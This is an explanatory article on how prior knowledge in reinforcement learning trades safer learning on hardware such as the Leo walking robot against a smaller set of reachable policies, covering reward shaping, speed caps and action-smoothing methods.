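# Prior knowledge in reinforcement learning: safer learning and a smaller set of reachable policies

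## Why give a learning controller prior knowledge at all?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Engineers use the method for robots, vehicles and other machines whose behaviour is hard to program by hand. On a physical machine, though, an error can be a fall, a collision or a stripped gear.

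Designers usually reduce that damage by building in prior knowledge, meaning anything they supply before learning starts, such as a model of the machine, a cap on its speed, or an older controller that already does the job passably. Such knowledge can steer the learner away from harmful behaviour, but also away from good behaviour that the designer did not foresee. Researchers have described this trade-off since at least 1993, and its severity depends greatly on what the designer builds in.

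### How a controller learns by trial and error

One example is Leo, a small two-legged walking robot that Schuitema designed at Delft University of Technology specifically for learning on real hardware, as described in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots* (Schuitema, 2012). Leo is 50 cm tall and weighs 1.7 kg. It has a motor at each hip, knee and ankle, and a seventh for its single arm, which it uses to get up after a fall. A boom attached at the hip keeps it from falling sideways and makes it walk in circles.

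The *state* is the information the controller uses to choose its next move. For walking, Leo's state consists of ten numbers, the angles and angular velocities of the torso, both hips and both knees. An *action* is the move, here a voltage for each of the three motors that drive the two hips and the knee of the swinging leg. Each voltage can take seven values, which gives 7³ = 343 possible actions, and the controller picks one thirty times a second. Its *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state.

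Leo receives a *reward* after every action. It earns 300 points for each metre the swinging foot moves forward. It loses one point per time step, three points per joule of electrical work in the hips and knees, and 125 points for a fall. Schuitema set the fall penalty above what the robot could earn by stretching the swinging leg as far as possible and toppling over. With a smaller penalty, the robot typically spent a lot of time doing this instead of trying to walk.

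What counts in the end is the *return*, the total reward that a policy collects, with later rewards discounted. For a state $x_k$ at step $k$ it is

$$G(x_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, r_{k+i+1}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the future loses weight. For Leo $\gamma$ is 0.996. At thirty steps a second, a reward some nine seconds away then counts for about a third of an immediate one, so the controller in effect looks several footsteps ahead.

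To find a policy with a high return, Leo's controller keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate a little, using the reward $r$ that has just arrived and its own estimate for the next state $s'$ and next action $a'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. A bad outcome affects this formula only through $r$, after it has happened.

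A controller that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether another action is better. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions it does not currently rate best. Leo picks a random action on 5% of its steps, which at thirty steps a second means three random jolts every two seconds. The problem is worse early in learning, because the estimates start as small random numbers and even the highest-rated action is arbitrary.

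### What exploration costs on hardware

In simulation, a fall wastes only a little computing time. Schuitema found that a simulated version of the robot Leo learned to walk on a flat floor in three hours or less. Learning took about five hours with a realistic control delay of 10 milliseconds, and about six when the measured bumps of the laboratory floor were added. The simulated robot fell at least 5,000 times while learning. These results are averages over 48 runs. The real robot did only one run, which lasted four and a half hours, and something broke every thirty minutes on average, usually a hip gearbox. That run also started from a hand-programmed walking controller, because Schuitema did not think the prototype could withstand thousands of falls.

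An early version of Leo walked for eight hours under a hand-programmed controller before breaking down, but lasted only five minutes when it had to learn to walk. Koryakovskiy (2018) cites the five-minute figure in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics* and attributes the early breakdown to the learning strategy, which sends large, rapidly changing torques through the gears. Each such failure meant taking the leg apart, replacing the gearbox and recalibrating the joint sensor.

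The five-minute figure can be compared fairly directly with the eight-hour one, since both concern one version of the robot under two kinds of control. Comparing it with the thirty-minute figure is harder because hardware and starting point may both have contributed to the difference, and their effects cannot be separated using these figures. Schuitema credited the longer life to better hardware, such as elastic couplings between motors and limbs and stronger brackets. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, instead attributed the difference to the phase of learning, with Leo lasting five minutes when it starts from scratch and half an hour when it refines a gait it already has.

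It is also unclear whether jerky random motion is the main cause of the failures. Meijdam fed random signals to motors of Leo's type on a test bench, and the three gearboxes tested lasted an average of 12,180 seconds, or about 3.4 hours. The bench used a higher voltage and a stiffer coupling than Leo does, and according to Meijdam's model, both should have made the gears fail sooner. Meijdam concluded that random motions explain only a small part of the five minutes. Koryakovskiy elsewhere names falls and foot impacts as significant contributors too. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because knowledge that smooths the motor commands does not by itself prevent falls.

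A controller can sometimes do all its learning in simulation. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that a good enough simulator, or enough recorded data, removes the need for safe exploration. But they also note that perfect simulators are rare for robots and vehicles. A policy that trains in simulation and then keeps learning on the machine still encounters situations outside the region where it is known to be safe.

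### Why some knowledge is unavoidable

García and Fernández (2014) argue in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that a learner exploring at random has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state as harmful. In a task where such a visit causes damage, the learner can apply the label only after the damage has occurred.

A cleverer algorithm does not get around this. Suppose two robots have behaved identically in every trial so far, but in a certain posture, a hard push from the hip would carry robot A into a longer stride and make robot B fall. A learner with only its own experience has the same data for both robots, so it must treat them alike. Either it tries the push and B falls, or it never tries the push and A never finds the longer stride. The learner can tell the robots apart beforehand only with information from outside the trials, such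 as a rough figure for each robot's mass and leg length.

Yang and colleagues restated the point more formally in February 2026, writing that safe exploration is "almost impossible" with a completely unknown model of the environment. They represent partial knowledge with an *uncertain model*, which assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states that must include the one that actually follows. An action counts as safe only if every state in its set is acceptable and leaves at least one further safe action available. Without any knowledge, every set must contain all states, including failures, so no action counts as safe. Each piece of true knowledge shrinks the sets and allows some actions to count as safe.

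A learner can start from a small set of safe behaviours and discover some of the others by careful experiment, but only if the designer also supplies an assumption about how the machine responds. Yang and colleagues proved that data from inside the set help to enlarge it only if they carry information about what lies outside, which requires the machine to respond similarly to similar states and actions. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, make the more general point that a proof of safety can draw only on the assumptions and structure that somebody put into the problem.

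A heavier penalty for failure cannot replace prior knowledge, because it is applied only after a fall and does not show in advance which action leads to one. Van Diepen (2011), in *Avoiding failure states during reinforcement learning*, considered punishing Leo more severely for falling and warned against overdoing it. Schuitema had a related problem with penalties for time and energy. When these were too high, they hindered the robot's first footsteps, which sometimes made learning five or more times slower.

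This argument shows only that a learner without prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding harm, not that it will cause harm, and the risk is no concern where failures do little damage. The argument also doesn't establish how much prior knowledge a controller needs. Learning described as "from scratch" usually relies on knowledge that people have stopped noticing. Even the version of Leo that learned "from scratch" had a good deal of help. Schuitema left only three of the seven motors to the learner and gave the other four to simple position controllers, which kept the standing leg straight and the feet roughly at right angles to the shins. The learner also treated left and right steps as mirror images, which halved the memory it needed.

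### What a designer can supply

Prior knowledge comes in several forms, and they ask quite different things of the person who provides them.

- Physical assumptions concern the construction and materials of the machine. Gear teeth suffer when the torque on them changes sign, because the slack between them closes with a knock. A designer who knows this can forbid large jumps in motor voltage without knowing anything about walking.
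- An approximate model predicts what the machine will do next. The simulated Leo that Koryakovskiy used contains the masses, lengths and moments of inertia of the robot's parts. It leaves out a delay of about 13 milliseconds and the way friction varies with motor temperature and torque. The difference between what such a model predicts and what the real machine does goes by the name of *model-plant mismatch*.
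- A nominal controller is an existing controller, usually safe but not optimal, on which learning can build. Schuitema wrote one for Leo from a few simple rules. One of them bends the knee of the swinging leg at full voltage for the first 0.184 seconds after the heel strikes, then straightens it again.
- Demonstrations are recorded examples of the task. García and Fernández recorded what an existing controller did while it kept a simulated helicopter hovering.
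- Constraints mark off states or actions that the learner must not use. Brunke and colleagues give the lane of a self-driving car as an example of a limit on states, and the maximum output of a motor as a limit on actions.
- An order of tasks tells the learner what to practise first. Koryakovskiy had simulated robots learn to balance before they learned to walk. A close relative is the subgoal, an intermediate point to aim for on the way to the real goal. Van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues, in *Accelerating reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals in a hierarchical framework*, halved the learning time of a robot leg that had to step up onto a platform.

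The boundaries between these kinds of knowledge are not sharp, since a designer can record demonstrations from a nominal controller or derive constraints from a model. Brunke and colleagues divide the field differently, into knowledge of the model, of the constraints and of the cost function (the counterpart of the reward). Each has a part that the designer knows and a part left to learning. For the model they write $f = \bar f + \hat f$, where $\bar f$ is the prior model and $\hat f$ is its error. A designer can therefore supply a model without trusting it completely.

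### The price

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993) chose the actions from which a learner could build its policy so as to exclude most unacceptable policies before learning began. They acknowledged that "learning may result in a suboptimal solution", but thought this trade-off appropriate in many problems.

Two decades later, this trade-off had become routine. Schuitema observed that nearly all the researchers who had taught real robots this way had first narrowed the choice of policies, typically to a family of stable control functions with a few adjustable parameters. This prevented damage and left fewer policies to try. Schuitema objected that someone has to know the task well enough to design the family, and the maker of a household robot knows the robot but not the homes where it will be used.

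Koryakovskiy's dissertation, *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, examines this trade-off, with Leo as the main test case. Its abstract says that prior knowledge can increase safety but can also "severely limit a possible solution set and hamper learning performance". The *solution set* is all the policies the learner can end up with, so if the best policy lies outside it, no amount of practice will find it. Hampered learning is a separate and vaguer problem. A good policy may still be within reach, but the learner takes longer to find it or settles for a worse one. This is compatible with Schuitema's remark that fewer candidates mean faster learning, because the effect depends on which candidates are removed.

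Koryakovskiy therefore called for methods that reach the learning goal with "the minimum of prior knowledge and damage". It makes sense for designers to use little prior knowledge, because it takes effort to collect, but the amount used is only a rough measure of how many policies the learner can no longer reach. A complete but approximate model may exclude no policies if it is used only to suggest where to look, while a single badly placed speed limit can exclude every fast gait.

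Researchers still complain that prior knowledge puts some policies out of reach. Yang and colleagues write that limits set by human designers are usually too restrictive, and that a safe zone can be too small for the controller to accomplish any task in it.

Koryakovskiy also questioned the belief, described in the dissertation as common among computer scientists, that the way to protect a robot is simply to make it learn faster. Koryakovskiy considered this reasonable but not settled, because very fast learning needs a lot of prior knowledge and the experimenter must still keep the robot safe while it learns.

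This raises three research questions. First, how does the exploration strategy affect damage to a real robot when the designer knows little more than some physics of the hardware? Second, how can an approximate model reduce the risk, either on its own or together with a nominal controller? Third, what can be done without a model, and might a robot then suffer less damage if it practised a sequence of tasks, roughly as children sit, crawl and balance before they walk?

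## When does prior knowledge rule out good policies?

A robot may learn only a slow walk for several reasons. Every faster gait might eventually break it, the designer's assumptions might have excluded some faster gaits that are safe, or the robot might have been free to walk faster but never learned how. The slow walk looks the same in each case, but the first calls for a sturdier robot, the second for better assumptions, and the third for more practice. Comparing three sets of policies distinguishes these causes.

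### Three nested sets

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies a machine could run, $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ the set of safe ones, and $\Pi_K$ the solution set, which contains the policies that the built-in knowledge $K$ allows. If $K$ works as the designer intends, every allowed policy is safe, so $\Pi_K \subseteq \Pi_{\text{safe}} \subseteq \Pi$.

"Safe" needs an exact meaning here, because a machine can be past saving well before it fails. A car doing full speed one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, therefore start from the states in which a controller can still avoid failure for ever. The largest set of such states is the maximal safe set, $\Omega^*$. In a state $s$ inside it, the safe actions are

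$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : \text{every state that can follow } s \text{ and } a \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\,\},$$

and a safe policy takes only such actions. No other policy can guarantee to keep the machine out of failure from every state in $\Omega^*$.

This standard is strict because it tolerates no failures. Brunke and colleagues also describe weaker standards, in which the designer requires a constraint to hold only with a chosen probability, or merely encourages it by penalising violations. A designer who accepts a small probability of failure has a larger $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$.

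Now write $J(\pi)$ for the return of a policy $\pi$, and $J^*$, $J^*_{\text{safe}}$ and $J^*_K$ for the best returns in the three sets. If the learner ends up with the policy $\hat\pi$, its shortfall from the unconstrained optimum is

$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J^* - J^*_{\text{safe}}}_{\text{cost of safety}} + \underbrace{J^*_{\text{safe}} - J^*_K}_{\text{cost of excess caution}} + \underbrace{J^*_K - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

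The middle quantities cancel, so the equation holds for any machine and any learning method.

Neither the performance lost to safety nor the learning error can be negative, because the best policy in a set is at least as good as the best policy in any part of it. Prior knowledge does not reduce the performance lost to safety. Only a different machine or a looser definition of failure would reduce it.

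Strictly speaking, the drawback of prior knowledge is the reward lost to excess caution. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive safe set can keep a learner from high rewards, but they also prove that a filter that blocks exactly the unsafe actions causes no such loss. More generally, there is no loss as long as at least one of the best safe policies remains available, however many others the designer rules out. Leo, for instance, treats left and right steps as mirror images, which rules out every limp. On a perfectly symmetric robot and floor, this would lose no reward. But Leo walks in circles on a boom, so its best gait may well be slightly lopsided, and in that case Leo could not learn it.

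### Why a smaller set can still pay

Removing policies from $\Pi_K$ can only raise the cost of excess caution or leave it where it was. It often lowers the learning error, because the learner has fewer candidates to tell apart. A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose a learner divides $T$ trials equally among $N$ policies, whose returns vary randomly between 0 and 1, and keeps the one with the highest average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that the learning error is no more than

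$$\sqrt{\frac{2N\ln(40N)}{T}}.$$

With 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.11 for ten policies and 0.41 for a hundred. By these guarantees, discarding ninety of the hundred policies is worthwhile as long as the best of the remaining ten is less than 0.30 worse than the best of the hundred. The bound is pessimistic, and real learners do better by using what they learn about one policy to judge similar ones. They still face the same tradeoff, but discarding policies helps less as more trials become available. With a million trials, the two guarantees differ by only 0.03.

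If some of the allowed policies are unsafe, $J^*_K$ can exceed $J^*_{\text{safe}}$, which makes the return lost to excess caution, $J^*_{\text{safe}} - J^*_K$, negative. The apparent gain is the extra return that a policy can earn by taking risks it should not take. A positive difference doesn't prove that the allowed policies are safe, because a badly chosen limit can exclude the best safe policies while allowing some unsafe ones with low returns.

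### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a vehicle is 16 m from a wall and can brake at 8 m/s². At a speed $v$ it needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop when it brakes at $a$, so the highest speed from which it can still stop in time is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 8 \times 16} = 16 \text{ m/s}.$$

The designer does not know the true braking power and has to assume a value. A cautious designer assumes 2 m/s², perhaps with a wet road in mind, and caps the speed at $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 16} = 8$ m/s. An optimistic designer assumes 12.5 m/s² and allows $\sqrt{2 \times 12.5 \times 16} = 20$ m/s. At that speed the vehicle cannot stop. It reaches the wall at

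$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 16} = \sqrt{144} = 12 \text{ m/s}.$$

As a numerical example of the split, suppose the return is the vehicle's speed in m/s as it passes the 16 m mark, after which it brakes as hard as it can. Its top speed is 30 m/s, crashes do not affect the reward, and in both cases the learner settles 1 m/s below the cap.

| | Cautious designer | Optimistic designer |
|---|---|---|
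| Assumed braking | 2 m/s² | 12.5 m/s² |
| Speed cap | 8 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Cost of safety | 30 − 16 = 14 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| Cost of excess caution | 16 − 8 = 8 | 16 − 20 = −4 |
| Learning error | 8 − 7 = 1 | 20 − 19 = 1 |
| Total shortfall | 23 | 11 |
| Outcome at the speed cap | Stops after 4 m | Hits the wall at 12 m/s |

The optimistic designer's total is less than half the other's, so anyone comparing the two by return alone would choose the vehicle that crashes.

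The example also shows why designers tend to set the cap too low rather than too high. A cap 1% below the true limit reduces the vehicle's speed by only 0.16 m/s, while a cap 1% above it lets the vehicle reach the wall at about 2.3 m/s. A low cap greatly reduces speed only when the assumption behind it is far off, as with the designer who assumes a quarter of the true braking power and so halves the speed.

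Now suppose the reward subtracts 100 points for a crash. Speeds above 16 m/s are then no longer worthwhile, so $J^*$ falls to 16 and no return is lost to safety. The optimistic cap of 20 m/s still permits 16 m/s, so no return is lost to excess caution either. But a learner that tries speeds between 16 and 20 m/s will still crash during training. The split between these two losses describes the policies available at the end of learning, so a designer who cares about damage along the way has to count that damage separately.

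### Hard restrictions

The speed cap is a *hard restriction* because no amount of practice takes the cautious designer's vehicle past 8 m/s. If the designer had instead started the learner at 8 m/s without capping it, it could still have reached 16 m/s. That would have been a *soft bias*, which makes some policies harder to find but excludes none. More practice can reduce any learning error that a soft bias adds, but not the loss from excess caution that a hard restriction causes.

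Some hard restrictions do not look like restrictions at all. A designer often writes the policy as a formula with a few adjustable numbers $\theta$ and leaves the learner to tune them. Any behaviour that the formula cannot express is then out of reach, although nobody has forbidden it. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, reviewed methods that let robots learn within about a dozen trials or a few minutes. They describe the choice of formula as a trade-off between being expressive and being easy to search. A formula is expressive enough if

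$$J^* - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) < \delta$$

for some shortfall $\delta$ that the designer can accept. Safety does not appear in this condition, so $\delta$ has to cover the cost of safety and the cost of excess caution together.

One policy in the survey, for a robot that gets hold of a ball, has only four parameters, which the robot tuned in just 672 trials. But a policy with so few parameters may fall far short of the best possible one, and Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how much better a richer formula would have done. The loss from excess caution is generally hard to measure. The wall example shows this loss only because the true braking power is given.

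For movements, designers often use splines, which are smooth curves that a handful of numbers determine, or lists of way-points for the robot to pass through. Another common choice is the *dynamic movement primitive*, which combines a spring and damper with a learned push:

$$\omega\,\ddot\xi = \alpha\big(\beta(\xi^g - \xi) - \dot\xi\big) + s\,f_\theta(s), \qquad \omega\,\dot s = -\alpha_s s.$$

Here $\xi$ is a position, such as a joint angle, and $\xi^g$ is the goal. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the stiffness and damping of the spring, and $\omega$ sets the pace of the movement. The clock variable $s$ starts at 1 and decays to 0 at a rate set by $\alpha_s$. The learner adjusts only the push $f_\theta$. Since $s$ multiplies this push, its effect fades and the spring pulls the movement to its goal whatever the learner has done.

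The formula can only produce movements that end at $\xi^g$, which is usually what the designer wants. A less desirable restriction is that the learned push depends only on the clock, so it stays the same even if something has just knocked the arm aside. The spring reacts to the knock, but learning cannot improve that reaction.

The remaining policies may also be unsafe. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to the planned movement, not to the robot following it. For example, a leg can converge to its target angle while the robot falls over.

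Restricting a policy to a few parameters makes the search feasible. A four-legged robot learned to walk in around 100 trials using Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the return depends on the parameters. Its policy had 15 well-chosen parameters. The modelling gets exponentially harder as the number of parameters grows, so such experiments use policies with few parameters. It is unknown how much return was lost by restricting the robot's policy to 15.

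### Soft biases

Intelligent Trial and Error, which the same survey describes, combines a hard restriction with a soft bias. It prepares a six-legged robot for injuries by running a simulator of the intact robot, which yields about 15,000 good policies from a space with 36 parameters. After a leg breaks, the robot searches only among these policies, so it cannot use a gait that isn't stored. The simulator was wrong about the damaged robot, but the simulated return of each policy serves only as a first guess. When the robot tests a policy, the measured result corrects the guesses for that policy and for similar ones. With this method, the robot found a way to walk with a missing or shortened leg in under two minutes.

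A designer who knows roughly where the goal lies can also bias the search through reward shaping, such as by giving the learner a bonus for approaching the goal. This easily goes wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for driving towards its goal and was not penalized for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 m radius around the starting point. The bonus changed which policy scored best, although it removed no policies.

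Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, that says how promising the state looks. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ the learner then receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

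$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode, the sum is simply $-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task without an end, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks to nothing and gives the same result, as long as the potentials are bounded. So for every policy $\pi$,

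$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Adding a potential to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Each part of the three-part split is a difference between two returns, so this amount cancels there too. A bad potential therefore leaves $J^*_K$ unchanged relative to the other returns, whereas a bad fixed policy formula lowers it permanently.

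In Klassen's small version of the bicycle problem, without discounting, each step scores −1 and reaching the goal scores 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step forward, a step forward and a step back together score 3 − 2 = 1, so going back and forth forever scores more than reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the step back loses those 3 points and the round trip scores −2, as it did without a bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of bonus can guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

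*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners. One receives the extra rewards from a fixed potential $\Phi$, and the other receives none but adds $\Phi(s)$ to its initial estimates $Q(s,a)$. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections to their estimates at every step. They also choose actions in the same way under the usual exploration rules, which depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. A fixed potential therefore amounts to a first guess about the returns, which the learner can correct from experience.

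### What a bad first guess costs

A learner can take very long to overrule its prior knowledge. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by drawing exploration away from the useful states. Even an ideal potential may not help. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the true optimal return from each state as its potential. The learner quickly found the way to the goal when its initial estimates were 0 or 0.01, but with initial estimates of 1 or −1 it had not settled on a route after 100,000 steps.

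Under this potential, the right action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every wrong one earns less. A learner whose estimates start at 1 lowers its estimate of every action it tries, including the right one, and so goes on to try all the others. If its estimates start at −1, it raises its estimate of the first mediocre action it tries and repeats that action. To correct this, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant that matches the initial estimates. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards made learning only marginally faster than ordinary bonuses did, but were much more robust to changes in their scale.

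The most telling experiment on safety is in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026). A simulated agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and it sees only a few cells around itself. Shaping the reward with a potential based on the shortest walkable path to the goal made the agent learn faster than it did with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, brought no detectable gain and more than doubled the deaths early in training. When the agent received a bonus for progress but no penalty for retreat, it failed to learn the task in all 20 runs.

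The extra deaths follow from the formula. The potential is −1 at the start and rises towards zero at the goal, but it must also be zero in the lava, because lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The difference cancels out over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy. But early in training the agent reacts to the rewards for single steps, and on a real machine each death would require a repair.

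### What each form of knowledge does

The Lamarr Institute's *Guided Reinforcement Learning* lists many points where designers can insert knowledge, including the robot's observations and actions, its reward, its training data, the order of its tasks and the simulator. Where the knowledge enters gives a first hint of its effect. Limits on actions tend to remove policies, while training data tend to bias the search. But most forms of knowledge can do either, depending on how the designer uses them.

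| Form of knowledge | Use | Effect on the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assumptions | Ban on abrupt changes of voltage | Removes policies that need them |
| | Penalty for abrupt changes | Biases the search; may change which policy scores best |
| Approximate model | Source of first guesses | Biases the search |
| | Veto on actions with bad predicted results | Removes policies |
| Nominal controller | Starting point for learning | Biases the search |
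| | Permanent part of the controller, with small corrections | Removes policies far from it |
| Demonstrations | Initial values of the parameters | Biases the search |
| | Boundary around the states shown | Removes policies that cross it |
| Constraints | Limit tighter than safety requires | Removes policies, some of them safe |
| | Limit that the hardware imposes anyway | Neither |
| Safety filter | Replacement of actions it judges unsafe | Removes policies; only unsafe ones if its judgement is exact |
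| Order of tasks | Easier tasks before the final one | Biases the search |
| Policy formula | Spline or movement primitive with adjustable numbers | Removes policies it cannot express |
| Reward shaping | Potential-based bonus | Biases the search |
| | Any other bonus | Biases the search; may change which policy scores best |

Sources differ on demonstrations. Koryakovskiy writes that demonstrations and suboptimal controllers limit the possibility of finding optimal solutions. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues recommend demonstrations because a flexible policy has many mediocre settings in which a learner can get stuck, and a good example lets it start near the best one. The two views are compatible. A demonstration that only sets the starting point rules out no policies, but a learner that improves in small steps may stop at the best policy nearby and never reach a better one further away.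 More trials with bolder exploration could get it there, but a robot as fragile as Leo can't withstand many of them. The demonstration may then limit the learner as much as a hard restriction would.

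## Does forbidding abrupt actions protect a robot?

A ban on abrupt changes of voltage, which should protect the gears, is one of the simplest physical assumptions a designer can build in. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017) tested several versions of the ban on a simulated Leo robot in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*. The gears lasted far longer, but the robot fell more often under the strictest version.

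### How each method picks an action

The simulated Leo updates its estimates $Q(s,a)$ with SARSA, the same rule the real robot uses. Each motor has seven possible voltages, from −10.7 to 10.7 V in steps of 3.57 V. An attempt lasts 25 seconds or until Leo falls. The simulator then puts the robot back upright, with every joint angle off by a random amount of up to 5°. The methods differ only in how they pick the next voltage.

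Leo usually explores with an *epsilon-greedy* rule, taking a completely random action on 5% of steps. The rule doesn't limit how much the voltage can change between steps, so a motor can go from full power forwards to full power backwards in a thirtieth of a second.

*PADA*, short for previous action-dependent action, comes from Meijdam. It considers only the last voltage and its two neighbours:

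$$a_k = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \{a_{k-1}-\Delta,\; a_{k-1},\; a_{k-1}+\Delta\}} Q(s_k, a), \qquad \Delta = 3.57\text{ V}.$$

The random 5% of actions come from the same three options. A full reversal now takes six steps, or a fifth of a second. A looser version, PADA-2, allows changes of up to two voltage levels either way, so a full reversal takes a tenth of a second.

A low-pass filter on the motor commands would also smooth them, but it alters an action after the learner has chosen it, so the learner no longer has access to the voltage the motor received. PADA avoids this problem because the estimate $Q(s,a)$ already depends on the action taken, and that action determines the options at the next step.

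*Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise* (OU) adds a slow random drift $n_k$ to the highest-rated action:

$$n_k = n_{k-1} + \theta(\mu - n_{k-1}) + \sigma g_k, \qquad a_k = \arg\max_a Q(s_k,a) + C\,n_k.$$

Here $g_k$ is a fresh random number at each step, $\mu = 0$ is the value the drift returns to, $\theta = 0.001$ sets how fast it returns, $\sigma = 0.02$ sets the size of the random changes, and $C = 10.7$ V converts the drift to a voltage. The drift typically changes by 0.2 V per step but takes about 33 seconds to fade, which is longer than an attempt. Leo therefore practises with a nearly constant extra voltage on its motors. *OU-PADA* picks the best of PADA's three options and then adds the drift.

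### How the study counts gear wear

The study counts the knocks that gear teeth take when the torque reverses. For each one, the simulator works out the torque from the voltage and the joint's speed, and from that the number $N_k$ of such blows that a tooth would survive. With 45 teeth sharing the load equally, the total fatigue after $K$ blows is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{45\,N_k}.$$

The gear fails when $J$ reaches 1, so a fatigue of 79 means roughly 79 worn-out gears. By Meijdam's formulas, doubling the stress on a tooth shortens its life about fourteenfold, and in a joint at rest, a reversal to 10.7 V uses up about thirty times as much of the gear's life as a reversal to 3.57 V. PADA reduces fatigue because the torque reverses less often and usually does so at a low voltage.

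### One kind of damage for another

The table gives averages over 50 runs per method. "Greedy" always takes the highest-rated action. The table also includes two of the hybrids that Koryakovskiy and colleagues devised. ε-PADA limits only the random 5% of actions, and ε-OU adds the drift on only 5% of steps. The time before failure is the predicted mean for a new gear, given first for the start of learning and then for the finished policy.

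| Method | Gear fatigue | Time before failure, start (min) | Time before failure, end (min) | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 79.1 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| ε-PADA | 55.5 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| ε-OU | 63.2 | 4.4 | 15.8 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| PADA | 1.86 | 339 | 699 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | 4.92 | 73 | 166 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
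| OU | 58.3 | 5.2 | 54 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| OU-PADA | 2.94 | 378 | 1,292 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Compared with epsilon-greedy, PADA cut gear fatigue by a factor of 42 but raised the number of falls by 44%. At the start of learning, a gear would last 339 minutes instead of four, although the margin of error is wide (± 251 minutes). The paper mistakenly states at one point that PADA "dramatically reduces" the time before failure, but its data show a large increase.

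Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that both effects occur because PADA keeps the voltage close to its last value. The gears therefore seldom reverse. But a robot that has started to topple may immediately need a strong push in the opposite direction, and PADA can only build up to it.

Random actions cause little of the gear damage. Greedy takes no random actions, yet its gears fail just as soon at the start as those of epsilon-greedy. Early in learning, the highest-rated voltage is itself arbitrary and changes abruptly. ε-PADA restrains only the random actions, so the gears suffer almost as much damage. The three methods with low fatigue also restrict the highest-rated action, which makes the limit a hard restriction on the final policy.

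PADA also has the lowest return in the table, but the limit probably explains only part of this. OU-PADA applies the same limit to its highest-rated action and reaches 2,811, well above epsilon-greedy. Good gaits therefore exist within the limit, and PADA mostly failed to find them. Much of its shortfall looks like learning error in the three-part split. The gap of about 700 points between OU and OU-PADA better indicates how much the limit itself may reduce return.

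### Are slow reactions really to blame?

If slow reactions cause the extra falls, loosening the limit should prevent some of them and wear the gears more. PADA-2 fits this prediction, with 42% fewer falls than PADA and 2.6 times the fatigue.

Epsilon-greedy, which has no limit, fell more often than PADA-2, so removing the limit altogether did not reduce falls further. This is probably because the limit also softens random actions, which can knock the robot over. Greedy, which takes no random actions, fell least of all. A moderate limit may prevent most of the harmful jolts while still letting the robot move fast enough to recover.

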